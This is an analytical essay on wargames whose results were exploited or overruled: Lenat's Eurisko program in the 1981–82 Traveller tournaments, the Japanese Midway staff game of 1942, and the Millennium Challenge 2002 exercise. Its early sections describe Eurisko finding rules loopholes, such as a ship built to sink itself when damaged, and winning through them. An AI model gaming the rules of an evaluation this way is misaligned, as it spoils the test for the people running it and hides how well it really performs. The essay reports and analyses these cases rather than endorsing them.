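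Lenat told Johnson that the organisers released the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, but he had the draft and had evidently seen some of the proposals months earlier. He also had the previous year's general heuristics, which were still useful even though the old designs were not. One of them recommended choosing a value close to an extreme but not quite at it. In 1981 this had favoured a fleet of 96 ships when 100 were allowed. In 1982 it soon led to a ship with powerful weapons and almost no defence, and Lenat's opponent in the final resigned because of that ship before anyone fired. Most of the other ships in the new fleet were fast and had no armour, the opposite of the asteroids.

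According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One of them rewarded a player for destroying his own ship. A damaged ship reduced the whole fleet's agility, so Eurisko designed a ship that would fire on itself and sink when damaged. Housman had proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, which might have made this unnecessary. It is unclear how often, if ever, the ship sank itself in the tournament. Hobby Pages could not find a list of the 1982 fleet.

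Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then asked him not to come back and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He stayed away. His is the only first-hand account of this threat. In his main paper, revised in October 1982, he was still looking forward to the 1983 contest and its new rules, so the request presumably came later.

Changing the rules between tournaments is fairer than overriding a result, because every player starts the next game under the same conditions. It works well against someone who has memorised one trick, but less well against a program that can repeat the whole search. The organisers have to foresee how each new rule will combine with all the others, while the program only has to find one combination they missed. Excluding Lenat spared the organisers that work but left any remaining loopholes open to everyone else.

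### How much of the victory belonged to the program

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He credited the program with all the innovative designs and with recognising the value of most of them. He recognised the value of the rest, and removed mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of computer time.

There is good reason to credit Eurisko with much of the design. Lenat started it with the same sort of fleet that the human players favoured, and it moved a long way from there. He also had no experience of the game with which to guide it. But he made selections every morning, and he does not report how many heuristics he deleted or what would have happened if he had left them alone. The runner-up's fleet was similar to Eurisko's, though less extreme, and there is no sign that a program designed it, which suggests that a person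 could have found the winning approach without a computer.

A fair test would run Eurisko with and without the morning selection and compare both with purely random changes. Lenat gives no such comparison for the fleets. He did compare random and guided changes in a separate simulation of evolving animals, where random mutation achieved almost nothing and heuristics produced rapid progress.

Lenat's earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, seemed to be good at finding mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. He later realised that Lisp is so close to mathematics that even crude changes to the code often produced something meaningful, and he wrote that the program's success looked "much more like a fluke". *Beyond Fixed Representations* concludes from this that researchers should remove parts of a discovery system and measure the effect,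 instead of relying on an observer's impression that it has found something new. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) also mentions criticism of Lenat's methods, but credits him with showing that heuristics for mathematical discovery can be written down formally.

For decades other researchers could not check the work directly, because neither the code nor technical specifications came out until Lenat's death in 2023, according to a LessWrong article by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox. Repeating the tournament would also require its exact rules. The Traveller player petedavies tried to reconstruct the events some 35 years later, but could not be certain which edition of the ship-design rules the organisers had used in 1981, or whether they had added their own.

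### Exploits in an imaginary war

Eurisko's choice of a 101-person crew was a rules exploit, even though the ships were imaginary. Nobody has ever fought a war with armoured asteroids, so there is no real battle in which Eurisko's tricks would fail. But Traveller's rules deal with crews, damage and repairs, and people know roughly how those work. A rule that removes 270 people from a crew of 370, but only one from a crew of 101 after the same hit, makes no sense in any war.

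The repair trick was probably one too. It depended on the rules arranging each fleet in two fixed lines, which meant that an enemy fleet could not get past one tiny craft to reach the damaged ships behind it. Housman proposed letting fast ships raid the enemy's rear, which a real commander would presumably have tried.

The main idea, a large number of cheap, well-protected ships, is much harder to dismiss. It could be sound in a real war against an enemy who had spent all his money on a few big guns. But the tournament made it look better than it was, because Eurisko's ships never ran out of missiles and the fleet returned to full strength after each match. In a real war, a fleet that lost 50 of its 96 ships in the first battle would have to fight the second with 46.

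Lenat accepted that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and little that applied to real navies. He did not think this was a fault, because he had set out to win the tournament. He even thought the game's unreality had helped. Human designers borrowed ideas from real warfare, while Eurisko had no common-sense knowledge of what a fleet ought to look like and so tried designs they would not have considered.

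The loopholes spoiled the contest for the other players. Most matches in the tournament lasted two to four hours, but most of those against Eurisko ended in a few minutes. The loopholes could not mislead a navy, because nobody was using Trillion Credit Squadron to train officers or test a war plan.

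## The Japanese staff game before Midway, 1942

In May 1942 the Japanese navy used a wargame to rehearse its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll north-west of Hawaii. By the usual account, American bombers sank two Japanese aircraft carriers in the game and the admiral in charge overruled the result. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle a month later, and writers on wargaming have told the story ever since as a warning against overruling results.

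### Four days aboard the Yamato

According to Wong, in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, German officers introduced wargaming to the Japanese in the late nineteenth century, and it later became part of the regular course at the Japanese Naval Staff College. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, hosted the Midway game aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May and invited the senior officers taking part in the operation. In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the curator Rob Doane explains that Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, ran the game and acted as chief umpire. Ugaki therefore had final authority over the results of a game that tested his commander's plan.

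Under that plan, Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo's carriers would bomb Midway before troops landed. Yamamoto expected the invasion to draw out the American fleet, and his battleships would wait several hundred miles behind to ambush it. The players also worked through a landing in the Aleutian Islands and later operations against New Caledonia, Fiji, Australia and Hawaii. Few players had had time to study the plan. Nagumo or his staff played the carrier force, and an officer whose name is lost played the Americans.

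When aircraft attacked ships, the rules required an umpire to throw dice for the number of hits and then announce which ships had sunk. Ugaki could overrule the umpire after seeing the result, whereas Meckel's umpire had to choose the odds before the throw.

The account of the disputed ruling comes from a book by two officers who were present, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. A naval wargames blogger quotes the passage at length in *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011). In the game, land-based aircraft attacked Nagumo's carriers while his own planes were away bombing Midway. Okumiya, an umpire, threw the dice and announced nine hits, which sank the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so Kaga still sank but Akagi was only slightly damaged. When play moved on to New Caledonia and Fiji, Kaga was back in the Japanese fleet.

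Ugaki's first change was an override of the dice. Kaga's return was a reset, and the case for it is different.

### One book and many retellings

No records of the game survive. Doane treats Fuchida as the only eyewitness who described it, and doubts his account. Fuchida wrote in 1951 for Japanese readers who were critical of their wartime leaders, and other parts of his account are wrong. For example, he claimed that Nagumo's planes were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive-bombers arrived, but official records showed the Japanese planes were still in their hangars.

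Doane leaves out Okumiya, who threw the dice. A post-war interrogation, WW2DB's *Interrogation Nav 20, Commander Masatake Okumiya*, lists him as air staff officer on the carrier Ryujo in June 1942, which matches the post the book gives him. Two participants therefore tell the story, but they wrote the book together, so they do not count as independent witnesses. The blogger suspects that blaming Ugaki protected Yamamoto's reputation and drew attention away from the two men's own part in the planning. An override of some kind probably happened, since the man who made the original ruling describes it in detail, but the book is much less reliable on Ugaki's motives.

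Later writers have changed the story in ways that affect its meaning. In 2002 a column in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, compared the Midway game with Millennium Challenge 2002, where the control staff also restored a sunken fleet. The column doesn't mention Ugaki. It says that several Japanese carriers sank and that the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors. Matthew Caffrey, a professor of wargaming quoted by a blogger, says that Ugaki restored both carriers and that the attackers were B-17s, the US Army's four-engined heavy bombers.

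*H-006-1* (Cox, 2017), an official US Navy history of the battle, gives a more damning account. The officer playing the Americans did exactly what their real commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, later did, with very similar results. The umpire ruled his actions "impossible" and reversed the Japanese losses. If this is right, the Japanese staff dismissed the kind of attack that later defeated them.

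Cox gives no source for this, but it resembles a story in *Shattered Sword*, a 2005 history of the battle by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully that he praises highly. In that story, American carriers come out early in the game and hit three Japanese carriers, but the attack is ruled impossible. The blogger traced the story to a 1946 pamphlet by Masataka Chihaya, a former Japanese naval officer, who had it second-hand and did not say when in the games it happened. Fuchida and Okumiya do not mention it, although it would have helped their case against Ugaki.

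According to a hobbyist's summary in *Midway 1942 Wargame* (2020), Gordon Prange's *Miracle at Midway* gives almost the opposite account, in which the officer playing the Americans knew he was outnumbered and kept his fleet at Pearl Harbor. The two accounts could describe different rounds of play, but Chihaya's is too poorly supported to rely on heavily.

### The lesson most writers draw

Fuchida and Okumiya complained that every operation in the game succeeded "without the slightest difficulty", largely because Ugaki kept overruling the umpires. Parshall and Tully, whom Doane quotes, call the game "four days of scripted silliness". On this view, the dice rolls had shown that the navy could lose its carriers at Midway, and Ugaki dismissed the result because it did not suit the plan.

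The battle seemed to prove the dice right. On the morning of 4 June, American dive-bombers wrecked Akagi, Kaga and a third carrier, Soryu. They caught the fourth, Hiryu, that afternoon. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey counted four hits on Kaga, three on Soryu and two on Akagi, which makes nine, the same number that Okumiya had announced. (Cox gives Akagi only one.)

The match is a coincidence. Carrier aircraft dropped the bombs that destroyed those ships, while the nine hits in the game came from land-based aircraft. Judging Ugaki's ruling by the battle means looking at the aircraft based on Midway, which did not hit any carriers.

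### Were nine hits too many?

Rubel defends the ruling, writing that the dice had given a highly improbable success to level bombers. These drop their bombs while flying straight, usually from high up, so a ship can turn while the bombs are falling. A dive-bomber dives towards its target and releases its bombs much lower, which gives the ship far less time to evade.

The battle supports Ugaki on this point. Cox reports that B-17s dropped more than 320 bombs on Japanese ships without a hit. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway Interrogation of Japanese Officials*, a Captain Amagai, questioned about the loss of Kaga, likewise reported no hits from level bombing. If each bomb had independently had a 1% chance of hitting, which is a generous assumption, all 320 would have missed in only about one battle in 25. Even at that rate, nine hits would take an average of 900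 bombs, and three would take 300. Ugaki's reduced figure was probably still too favourable to the bombers.

Rubel illustrates the effect of luck with a game that a Naval War College class designed. A small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, but it rolled five hits in a row and crushed a larger Blue fleet. The chance of that is about three in 10,000. If the class had played the game a thousand times, the result would have stood out as a freak, but wargamers usually play once and have nothing to compare it with. Rubel thinks the Japanese umpires were right to keep luck from deciding a game meant to test each side's capabilities.

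Okumiya's throw may not have been lucky, though. His book gives neither the number of bombers nor the table that converted dice into hits, so nobody can work out the odds of nine hits. Doane mentions a pair of dice. If the umpire took their total as the number of hits, which is only a guess, nine would come up four times in 36 and three only twice. The throw would then have been ordinary, and the fault would lie in a rule that gave the bombers seven hits on average. Reducing one result would leave that rule in place for the next attack, and for Japanese attacks on American ships if the same rule governed them.

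Rubel's defence also assumes that the attackers were level bombers. Fuchida and Okumiya mention only "land-based aircraft", which could include dive-bombers. Nagumo's report on the battle gives Rubel's assumption some indirect support. According to the blogger's summary, the Japanese expected to find a squadron of army bombers on Midway, along with fighters and flying boats, but no dive-bombers. If the staff had used a similar estimate in May, the bombers in the game would have been army bombers rather than dive-bombers.

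Midway also had dive-bombers and torpedo planes. They missed too, and many did not return. Ugaki's ruling was therefore accurate as a forecast of hits, whichever type of aircraft he had in mind, although one battle cannot show what those planes would have done with better coordination or more luck.

Counting hits also left out the delay that attacks could cause. Cox explains that the attacks from Midway and those by the American carriers' torpedo planes lasted about two and a half hours. Nagumo's ships had to keep dodging, launching fighters and landing them, so they could not bring up their own bombers for a strike. When the American dive-bombers arrived, that strike was still more than 45 minutes from ready. Umpires who ruled that every attack missed would still have ignored this delay if they let the Japanese carriers carry on as before.

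The strongest evidence against Ugaki is the pattern of his rulings. Fuchida and Okumiya write that he also altered air combat results, always in Japan's favour. An umpire who was only correcting freak results would sometimes have changed ones that favoured Japan. If Fuchida and Okumiya are right, Ugaki was protecting the plan, even if his most famous ruling was reasonable. But they don't list the other rulings, and a grudge would distort this part of their account more than any other.

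### Bringing back the Kaga

Kaga's return looks worse than the reduced hits, because Ugaki had already accepted that the ship was lost. A reader's comment under *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* credits the historian Alan Zimm with the defence that the staff wanted to rehearse the attacks on New Caledonia and Fiji, which would have been pointless without the ships they required.

If everyone treated what followed as a separate game, the staff could have learned how the later operations might go if the carriers survived Midway. They should also have asked what would happen to those operations if the carriers were lost. The actual loss of four carriers in June led the navy to postpone the operations and later cancel them.

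### The question about American carriers

Rubel criticizes the staff much more harshly over another moment in the game. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed Nagumo's ships while his planes were raiding Midway, and the staff seem to have ignored the question. Rubel again relies on Fuchida's book. In Prange's version, as the blogger reports it, Ugaki himself worried about how Nagumo would deal with American carriers, and Minoru Genda, Nagumo's air staff officer, dismissed the problem with a boast about "one touch of an armoured sleeve". If this version is right, Ugaki pointed out the danger that most retellings accuse him of hiding.

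The staff assumed that the Americans would learn of the operation only when Midway came under attack. A fleet that left Pearl Harbor then would arrive too late for an ambush, so the danger was easy to dismiss. This assumption did more to keep the American carriers out of the game than Ugaki's interference with the dice. In fact, American codebreakers had discovered the target and the approximate date, and Nimitz had three carriers waiting north-east of the island. Rubel explains that to admit the Americans might know in advance, the planners would have had to give up the surprise on which the whole plan rested, and they had no time to write another.

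The staff gave the question some thought. The blogger points out that Yamamoto ordered Nagumo to keep half his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships, in case carriers appeared. A second game followed later in May. According to the blogger's summary of Parshall and Tully, the American carriers did come out this time. Both sank, but Japan lost one carrier and had two more damaged. Those losses would have upset the navy's plans for the rest of 1942, yet there is no sign that anyone overruled the result. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009) adds that this game, which ended on 25 May, exposed a gap in the planned air searches. Nagumo's force sailed on 27 May.

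The second game makes it hard to blame the defeat on an override, because an unwelcome result stood and the staff still changed very little. Yamamoto's order was useful only if scouts found the American carriers in time to attack them. Rubel thinks the staff should at least have sent more searches into the area north-east of Midway. On 4 June, Nagumo broke the order, Cox notes, when he began rearming his reserve planes for another raid on the island before he knew that any carriers were near.

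Ugaki could have corrected the hits and still learned from the game. Okumiya's dice raised the questions of whether bombers from Midway could sink Akagi and Kaga, and what Nagumo would do if a capable enemy struck while half his planes were away. Ugaki was entitled to rule that the bombers probably could not sink the two carriers. He could then have made Nagumo's staff replay the game from the moment of the attack, with dive-bombers from American carriers in place of the bombers from Midway.

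Under the British navy's wargame rules of 1921, umpires were similarly supposed to take back moves that would obviously never happen at sea. The rules also included a warning that an exercise was of little value unless the officers stopped to discuss each important situation as it arose. The blogger cites the rules to show that revising results was normal practice, and suggests that Japan, then Britain's ally, may have known them.

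## Millennium Challenge 2002: the attack that sank the fleet

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military exercise in which the opposing side sank much of a simulated American fleet on the fourth day. The control cell put ships back so the exercise could continue. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine Corps lieutenant general who commanded the opposing side, complained that the organisers then scripted an American victory. Some writers take the sinking as proof that a weaker enemy could destroy the US Navy with old-fashioned methods. Others think Van Riper's attack succeeded because of flaws in the software and would have failed against real ships.

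### Real troops in a simulated war

The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, involved about 13,500 people and cost $250 million. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, Congress had asked for an event with both live and simulated forces. US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the armed services to fight together, organised the exercise.

General William Kernan, the head of that command, described the arrangements at a Pentagon briefing in September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real troops, ships and aircraft operated at nine sites in the United States, and other participants worked at 17 simulation sites. Technicians linked 42 programs that the services had built separately, so a real ship off California could also appear as a symbol in a simulated Persian Gulf.

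The scenario was set in 2007. Van Riper played Red, a renegade general who controlled more than half of an unnamed Middle Eastern country, widely understood to be Iran or Iraq, and had terrorist groups on his side. He had a team of 90 and Blue, under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, had 350, according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Blue had to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate Red's weapons of mass destruction and end his attempt to dominate the region.

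Joint Forces Command wanted to test Rapid Decisive Operations, a concept for using speed and better information to finish a campaign in weeks instead of months. Van Riper had reason to doubt that the organisers would let the concept fail. In a game the year before, the control cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The staff had assumed that future sensors would find them. Zenko writes that after Van Riper complained, someone promised him that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". On the eve of Millennium Challenge, Kernan said publicly that it was free play and that Red could win.

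### From ultimatum to missile salvo

Van Riper gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. It stayed secret for more than two decades. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024), archive researcher Nate Jones requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years later, after five agency reviews. Van Riper was an angry participant when he wrote it, but he included messages from the control staff and another officer's assessment of the damage, so the report does not rest on his word alone.

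Blue delivered a formal warning to Red's government on 23 July, the day before play began. Van Riper answered on the 24th and twice tried and failed to open talks. A declaration dated 25 July then gave him until 10 a.m. US Eastern time on the 27th to comply with eight demands, the last of which, according to Zenko, was surrender. In December 2003 he told the television series NOVA (*The Immutable Nature of War*) that he had less than 24 hours to respond. The dates on the documents allow at least 34 hours, so either the declaration reached him late or he remembered the deadline as tighter than it was.

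He decided to strike first because he assumed that Blue would attack anyway and that Red would gain nothing by waiting. The US government had recently announced that it might attack an enemy first. In every earlier wargame he knew, the United States had gone to war only after someone else's aggression.

On 26 July Red rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, keeping them over land. Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of Blue amphibious ships, which carry marines and their landing craft, entered the Gulf through the strait, and Van Riper attacked. According to his report, Blue's defences destroyed 12 Red ballistic missiles between 11:01 and 11:14 Greenwich time. If those missiles were part of this attack, as the date suggests, it began about three hours before the ultimatum ran out.

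Most of the damage came from cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, often just above the sea. According to Zenko, Red fired missiles from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. Speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. Van Riper explains that his staff worked out how many cruise missiles the ships could handle and "simply launched more than that", in a passage from Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* quoted in We Are The Mighty's *That time a Marine general led a fictional Iran*.

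A ship can track and shoot at only so many missiles at once. Suppose a group of ships can destroy 30 missiles between detecting them and being hit. Red may hit nothing if it sends 30 over an hour, but if it sends 50 together, 20 get through. Red therefore had to make its missiles arrive at the same time. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and Van Riper recalled that the whole attack took five or ten minutes.

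### Sixteen ships, nineteen or four

NOVA gives the usual figure of 16 ships sunk. *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002*, a 2025 retelling, gives the common breakdown of one aircraft carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships. Zenko counts 19, including the carrier, "several cruisers" and five amphibious ships. Ten cruisers is a surprising number for a force built around one carrier, because it would have been more than a third of the 27 the Navy had in 2002.

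According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged what the missile hits had done to each ship. He had commanded a unit that taught sailors firefighting and damage control, so he knew how much damage a ship could take. The report's table labels destroyed ships differently from ships that were out of action, which cannot fight but may still float. A writer who counts both as sunk will reach a higher total than one who counts only the destroyed ships. This could explain some of the disagreement between the published figures, though neither NOVA nor Zenko shows how the count was made.

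The officer's losses included four amphibious ships, one fewer than in the popular accounts. The control cell announced much smaller losses of four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the staff based this figure on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue. It therefore doesn't show how much damage the attack did.

When a reporter asked Kernan about the sinking of the Blue fleet, he replied, "True, it was." But he thought the simulation had made the attack far too easy.

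### Missiles that Blue could not shoot down

After the attack, an examination of the systems showed that Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from Red aircraft. Van Riper blames a previously unrecognised limitation in how the programs worked together. He does not describe it further, but linked programs can easily fail like this. For example, one program might create a missile when a Red aircraft fires, while the program controlling a Blue ship defends it only against missile types on its own list. If the missile's type were not on that list, the ship would take the hit as if it had no defences.

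The retired officer reassessed the damage, leaving out every hit by an air-launched missile, and concluded that Blue would have lost one ship fewer, the cruiser Antietam. On this evidence, the fault made little difference to the result.

The correction looks generous to Blue, because real defences would probably have let some of the air-launched missiles through. But whether it was generous also depends on how Blue's ships responded to missiles they could not destroy. If the ships ignored the air-launched missiles, they had more of their own missiles left to fire at those coming from land and sea. With working software, they would have divided their fire, and more of the land- and sea-launched missiles might have hit. If the ships fired at the air-launched missiles and failed to stop them, they wasted ammunition and time, and working software might have saved other ships besides the Antietam.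 Van Riper does not say which happened.

### Ships that jumped towards the shore

Kernan gave reporters two other reasons for the losses. Commercial shipping limited the Navy's training to certain lanes near the coast, and the real ships for the landing had to stay in them. The simulation then moved the ships' symbols to their real positions. Ships that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon were suddenly in plain view of Red's coast. Kernan said nobody on the staff had foreseen this, and "that's about the time he attacked."

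The move could have made a large difference. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes more than five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres, but only 67 seconds to cover 20. A fleet just off the beach is also easier to find than a distant one, because someone with binoculars can spot it.

The other problem was that the Navy's model, Joint Semi-Automated Forces, simulated conventional warfare at sea and could not handle a waterway busy with civilian traffic. As soon as the staff turned on the ships' self-defence systems, the systems began attacking commercial aircraft and shipping, so the staff shut that part of the model off. Kernan thought the shutdown might be why so many cruise missiles got through, but admitted that he had not yet studied the losses.

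If he was right, the shutdown mattered much more than the fault with air-launched missiles, because it could have weakened the ships against every cruise missile. Removing the air-launched hits does not correct for the shutdown. Kernan did not specify which defences the staff had turned off. Some of Blue's defences were evidently working, since they destroyed the 12 ballistic missiles that morning. Zenko also writes that the attack overwhelmed Aegis, the system that tracks and intercepts incoming missiles, which implies that Aegis was at least partly on.

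*Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on the naval affairs blog Naval Gazing, draws on Kernan's briefing for a version in which two computer bugs sank the fleet. The blogger found at least three conflicting accounts and no real way to choose between them. He concedes that the 752-page official report on the exercise does not give the bugs as the cause, but he also found the report short of detail, so the omission does not prove much.

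A reporter at the September briefing reasonably asked why putting ships close to a hostile coast should count as a mistake when the Navy said it wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, did not accept this and pointed to known "modeling anomalies", but he also wondered why Blue's staff had not anticipated the danger. A commenter on Naval Gazing takes the reporter's point further, arguing that marines have to cross coastal waters to land, so their ships must eventually come close, and a clever enemy can keep his missiles hidden until they do.

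The objection justifies testing ships near the shore, but not the way the simulation did it. A captain who chooses to approach a coast can first search it with aircraft, alert his crew and turn on every defence. Blue's ships were near the shore because of a rule about training lanes, apparently with some of their defences off.

The staff could have settled much of the argument by running the attack again with the fleet further out and its defences switched on. Kernan told reporters that the advantage of a simulation is that you can stop it, go back and do it again. Neither his briefing nor Van Riper's report mentions such a rerun, and without one nobody can say how many ships would have survived.

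### Weapons that did not exist

The simulation also contained errors in Blue's favour. Red had to supply detailed evidence for every weapon it wanted, and Van Riper writes that the control staff seemed to set a high standard. But Blue had equipment it was unlikely to own by 2007, including an airborne laser and a seabed listening system that the Navy had not formally approved as a requirement.

The clearest case is Blue's defence against ballistic missiles. Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors of two types. According to Van Riper, the Pentagon had already cancelled the programme for one type. The Navy expected its first 50 interceptors of the other type in 2008, a year after the war in the scenario. Even if all 50 had arrived early, Blue would have had 67 fewer interceptors than it fired. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from this supposed success.

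These interceptors probably saved few ships on 27 July. Cruise missiles hit the fleet, and commanders normally aimed ballistic missiles of that period at airfields, ports and other fixed targets. The extra interceptors would have protected Blue's bases on land, which might have been badly damaged in a fairer game.

A restriction on Red before the exercise mattered more to the fleet. The scenario skipped the 17 days in which Blue moved its forces into the region. Red had planned to lay mines during that time and to fire on American ships from merchant vessels that Blue could not identify. The control cell ruled this out because it wanted Blue to start with its plans intact, so a carrier group, an amphibious group and minesweepers were already inside the Gulf when play began. If Red had been allowed to attack then, Blue might have lost ships on the way in, and it might have become more cautious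 after the first mine exploded and kept the rest of the fleet out of range. The restriction may therefore have made it easier for Red to sink the fleet once play began.

Red was also not supposed to begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because there weren't enough staff to run the simulation around the clock. A real enemy could have attacked in the dark, when Blue's crews were tired. These errors can't be combined with the ones that hurt Blue to reach a fair result, because they affected different weapons at different times.

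### Did Red exploit the simulation?

Red's attack may have been partly a rules exploit, since a fleet further from shore with all its defences working might have stopped many more of the missiles. This would be true whether or not Van Riper knew about the errors and took advantage of them on purpose.

Naval Gazing says that Van Riper's attack "almost certainly" relied on the artificial conditions at the start. He could have guessed that the real ships had to stay in certain areas, as experienced players of such exercises often can. When Kernan called him "a pretty slick fellow" who knew exactly when Blue would have to do certain things, he was talking about Red's plan to use chemical weapons against the troops due to land. Blue had borrowed transport aircraft for that landing for only 36 hours. Kernan did not accuse Van Riper of knowing that the ships' symbols would jump.

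Van Riper had good reasons within the scenario to attack when he did. An ultimatum was about to expire, Blue had ignored the rehearsal, and a second group of ships had just sailed into range. He also had little access to the workings of the exercise. The organisers disconnected his computer from the control cell and filtered Blue's true positions out of the workstations he used to track his units. He could not have based his plan on the fault with air-launched missiles if, as he reports, nobody had recognised it before the attack. The NAVTAG officer, by contrast, could see the clock that warned him of missiles, and he waited for it.

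Stuart Slade, a naval analyst whom Naval Gazing cites, makes the harsher claim that Van Riper cheated by inventing the forces that sank the fleet. Blue's own intelligence makes this hard to believe. In a July 2002 assessment that Van Riper quotes, Blue's analysts noted that Red was flying groups of aircraft over the water, apparently to practise hitting an important American ship with missiles from land and air almost simultaneously. They would not have seen that training if Red had made up its strike force on the day.

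Some accounts blame the way the simulation displayed the attack. An anonymous writer in the forum thread *Could I get the Straight Dope on the Millennium Challenge 2002?* argues that crews would have seen only symbols for civilian boats and aircraft until the computer reported that their ships had sunk. Real sailors would have noticed a missile leaving a fishing boat. But this is a guess, because the writer was reasoning from a program used almost 20 years later and did not claim to have seen the attack.

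### Motorcycles and speedboats

The popular version of the story gives much of the credit to motorcycle couriers and small boats. It emerged from leaks within weeks of the exercise. On 10 September, StrategyPage (2002) reported that Red had sent all its orders by motorcycle and had used small boats to sink most of Blue's navy. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), published in October, described how a code word in a radio broadcast of the call to prayer had set off the attack on the ships, but said only that small boats had "presumably" carried it out.

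Critics also claimed later that the software delivered motorcycle couriers' messages as quickly as radio signals. At 80 kilometres an hour, a rider needs two and a half hours to carry an order 200 kilometres. Instant delivery would have let Red communicate at the speed of radio without Blue listening in.

The blogger behind Naval Gazing repeats this claim in the comments under his post and jokes that some of the riders must have been hypersonic. He says that he heard it from others, whom he does not name, and that he has no proof. No participant in the exercise makes the claim in Van Riper's report or at Kernan's briefing.

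The attack of 27 July did not need fast couriers. According to Van Riper's report, Red used couriers for its most sensitive messages and sent urgent tactical ones by other means. Control towers flashed lights to tell pilots to take off, which kept the airfields off the radio. His officers knew one another well and had general instructions that let them act without asking for orders. Red had also rehearsed the attack the day before, so riders could have delivered the plans in advance. Red then needed only a signal to begin, which a code word in a radio broadcast could provide almost instantly.

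Couriers would have handicapped Red much more once it had to respond to Blue's moves. The Naval Institute's author pointed out that an enemy who relies on them will keep reacting to events that are already over. If the simulation ignored this delay, it helped Red in the later fighting, but Van Riper gives no delivery times that would settle whether it did.

Naval Gazing also cites Slade for the claim that the boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their missiles. That is true of an ordinary speedboat, since a large anti-ship missile can weigh more than two tonnes. But purpose-built missile boats do carry such weapons. One of the blog's commenters mentions the Soviet Komar class, which carried two, although the boats handled badly in rough water. To check the claim, one would need to know which boats Red had and what the simulation allowed them to carry.

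It probably matters little for the result. Van Riper's report lists small boats among Red's unconventional weapons, along with fishing vessels, pirates, miniature submarines and captured freighters, and concludes that "these had minimal effects". He had no obvious reason to play down a successful tactic, since unconventional attack was one of the three parts of his strategy. A reporter at the September briefing also quoted him as saying that cruise missiles caused most of the naval losses.

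The small boats still had some basis in fact. Zenko includes the explosive speedboats in his account, and a boat full of explosives had badly damaged an American destroyer, the USS Cole, in 2000. Small boats also took part in the live exercise. NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, describes small target boats attacking ships on its sea range in California. Reports of those boats could have been mixed up with the simulated missile attack, though no source shows this.

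### The warning that Blue's staff missed

Cash thought the attack had revealed a real weakness in operational net assessment, one of the ideas under test. It was supposed to combine the knowledge of separate intelligence agencies and show Blue how its enemy would respond to each move. The organisers had promoted it, in Cash's words, as a "know-all, see-all tool". Cash could see both sides during the exercise, so he knew Red was preparing to strike, and he watched Blue's staff fail to notice.

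Blue had evidence of the coming attack. Its intelligence had described the training for a combined missile attack earlier in July, and most of the strike force had flown a rehearsal the day before. Cash said that Bell, the Blue commander, did sense what was coming. He and other senior commanders had been talking over the exercise's new communications network and concluded that their staffs' advice did not match what they felt was happening. Cash blamed the immature software and staff planning methods that had not changed to suit the new tools.

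Blue's staff missed Red's preparations before Red fired anything, so this failure does not depend on whether the simulation treated missiles correctly. Cash's account of it is also easier to trust than the number of ships lost, because Cash had helped to develop the concept and was admitting that part of it had not worked. A warning might not have saved the fleet, because the real ships had to stay in their training lanes and the simulated ones moved with them. But Blue's staff could still have asked for a check of the ships' defences, or bombed Red's airfields and launchers first.

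## Millennium Challenge 2002: the reset and the scripted ending

After Red's missiles sank much of the simulated fleet on 27 July 2002, the control cell restored Blue's ships so that the exercise could continue. Over the next two weeks it also dictated what Red could do and how the main events would end. These were separate decisions, though retellings usually treat them as a single decision to rig the game. The organisers had a good reason to reset the fleet, but the scripting is much harder to defend.

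### Putting the ships back

Gary Luck, a retired Army general, ran the control cell. Zenko reports that Luck telephoned General Kernan and told him, "Sir, Van Riper just slimed all of the ships." Kernan's immediate worry was the landing, because real paratroopers at Fort Bragg, marines off San Diego and soldiers at Fort Irwin were waiting to invade Red's territory on schedule and could not do so without a fleet. Kernan, who recalled that he "didn't have a lot of choice", ordered the control cell to refloat the ships.

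The control cell also announced the loss of only four ships. According to Van Riper's report, it based that figure on what Blue needed to carry on. This was worse than announcing the full losses and then restoring the ships, because the record showed Blue surviving a battle that Red had won. Kernan did admit to reporters in September that the fleet had sunk. But Van Riper writes that the announced results differed from the simulation's throughout the exercise, for air and land forces as well. An analyst who worked from the announced results could not have known how well either side had done.

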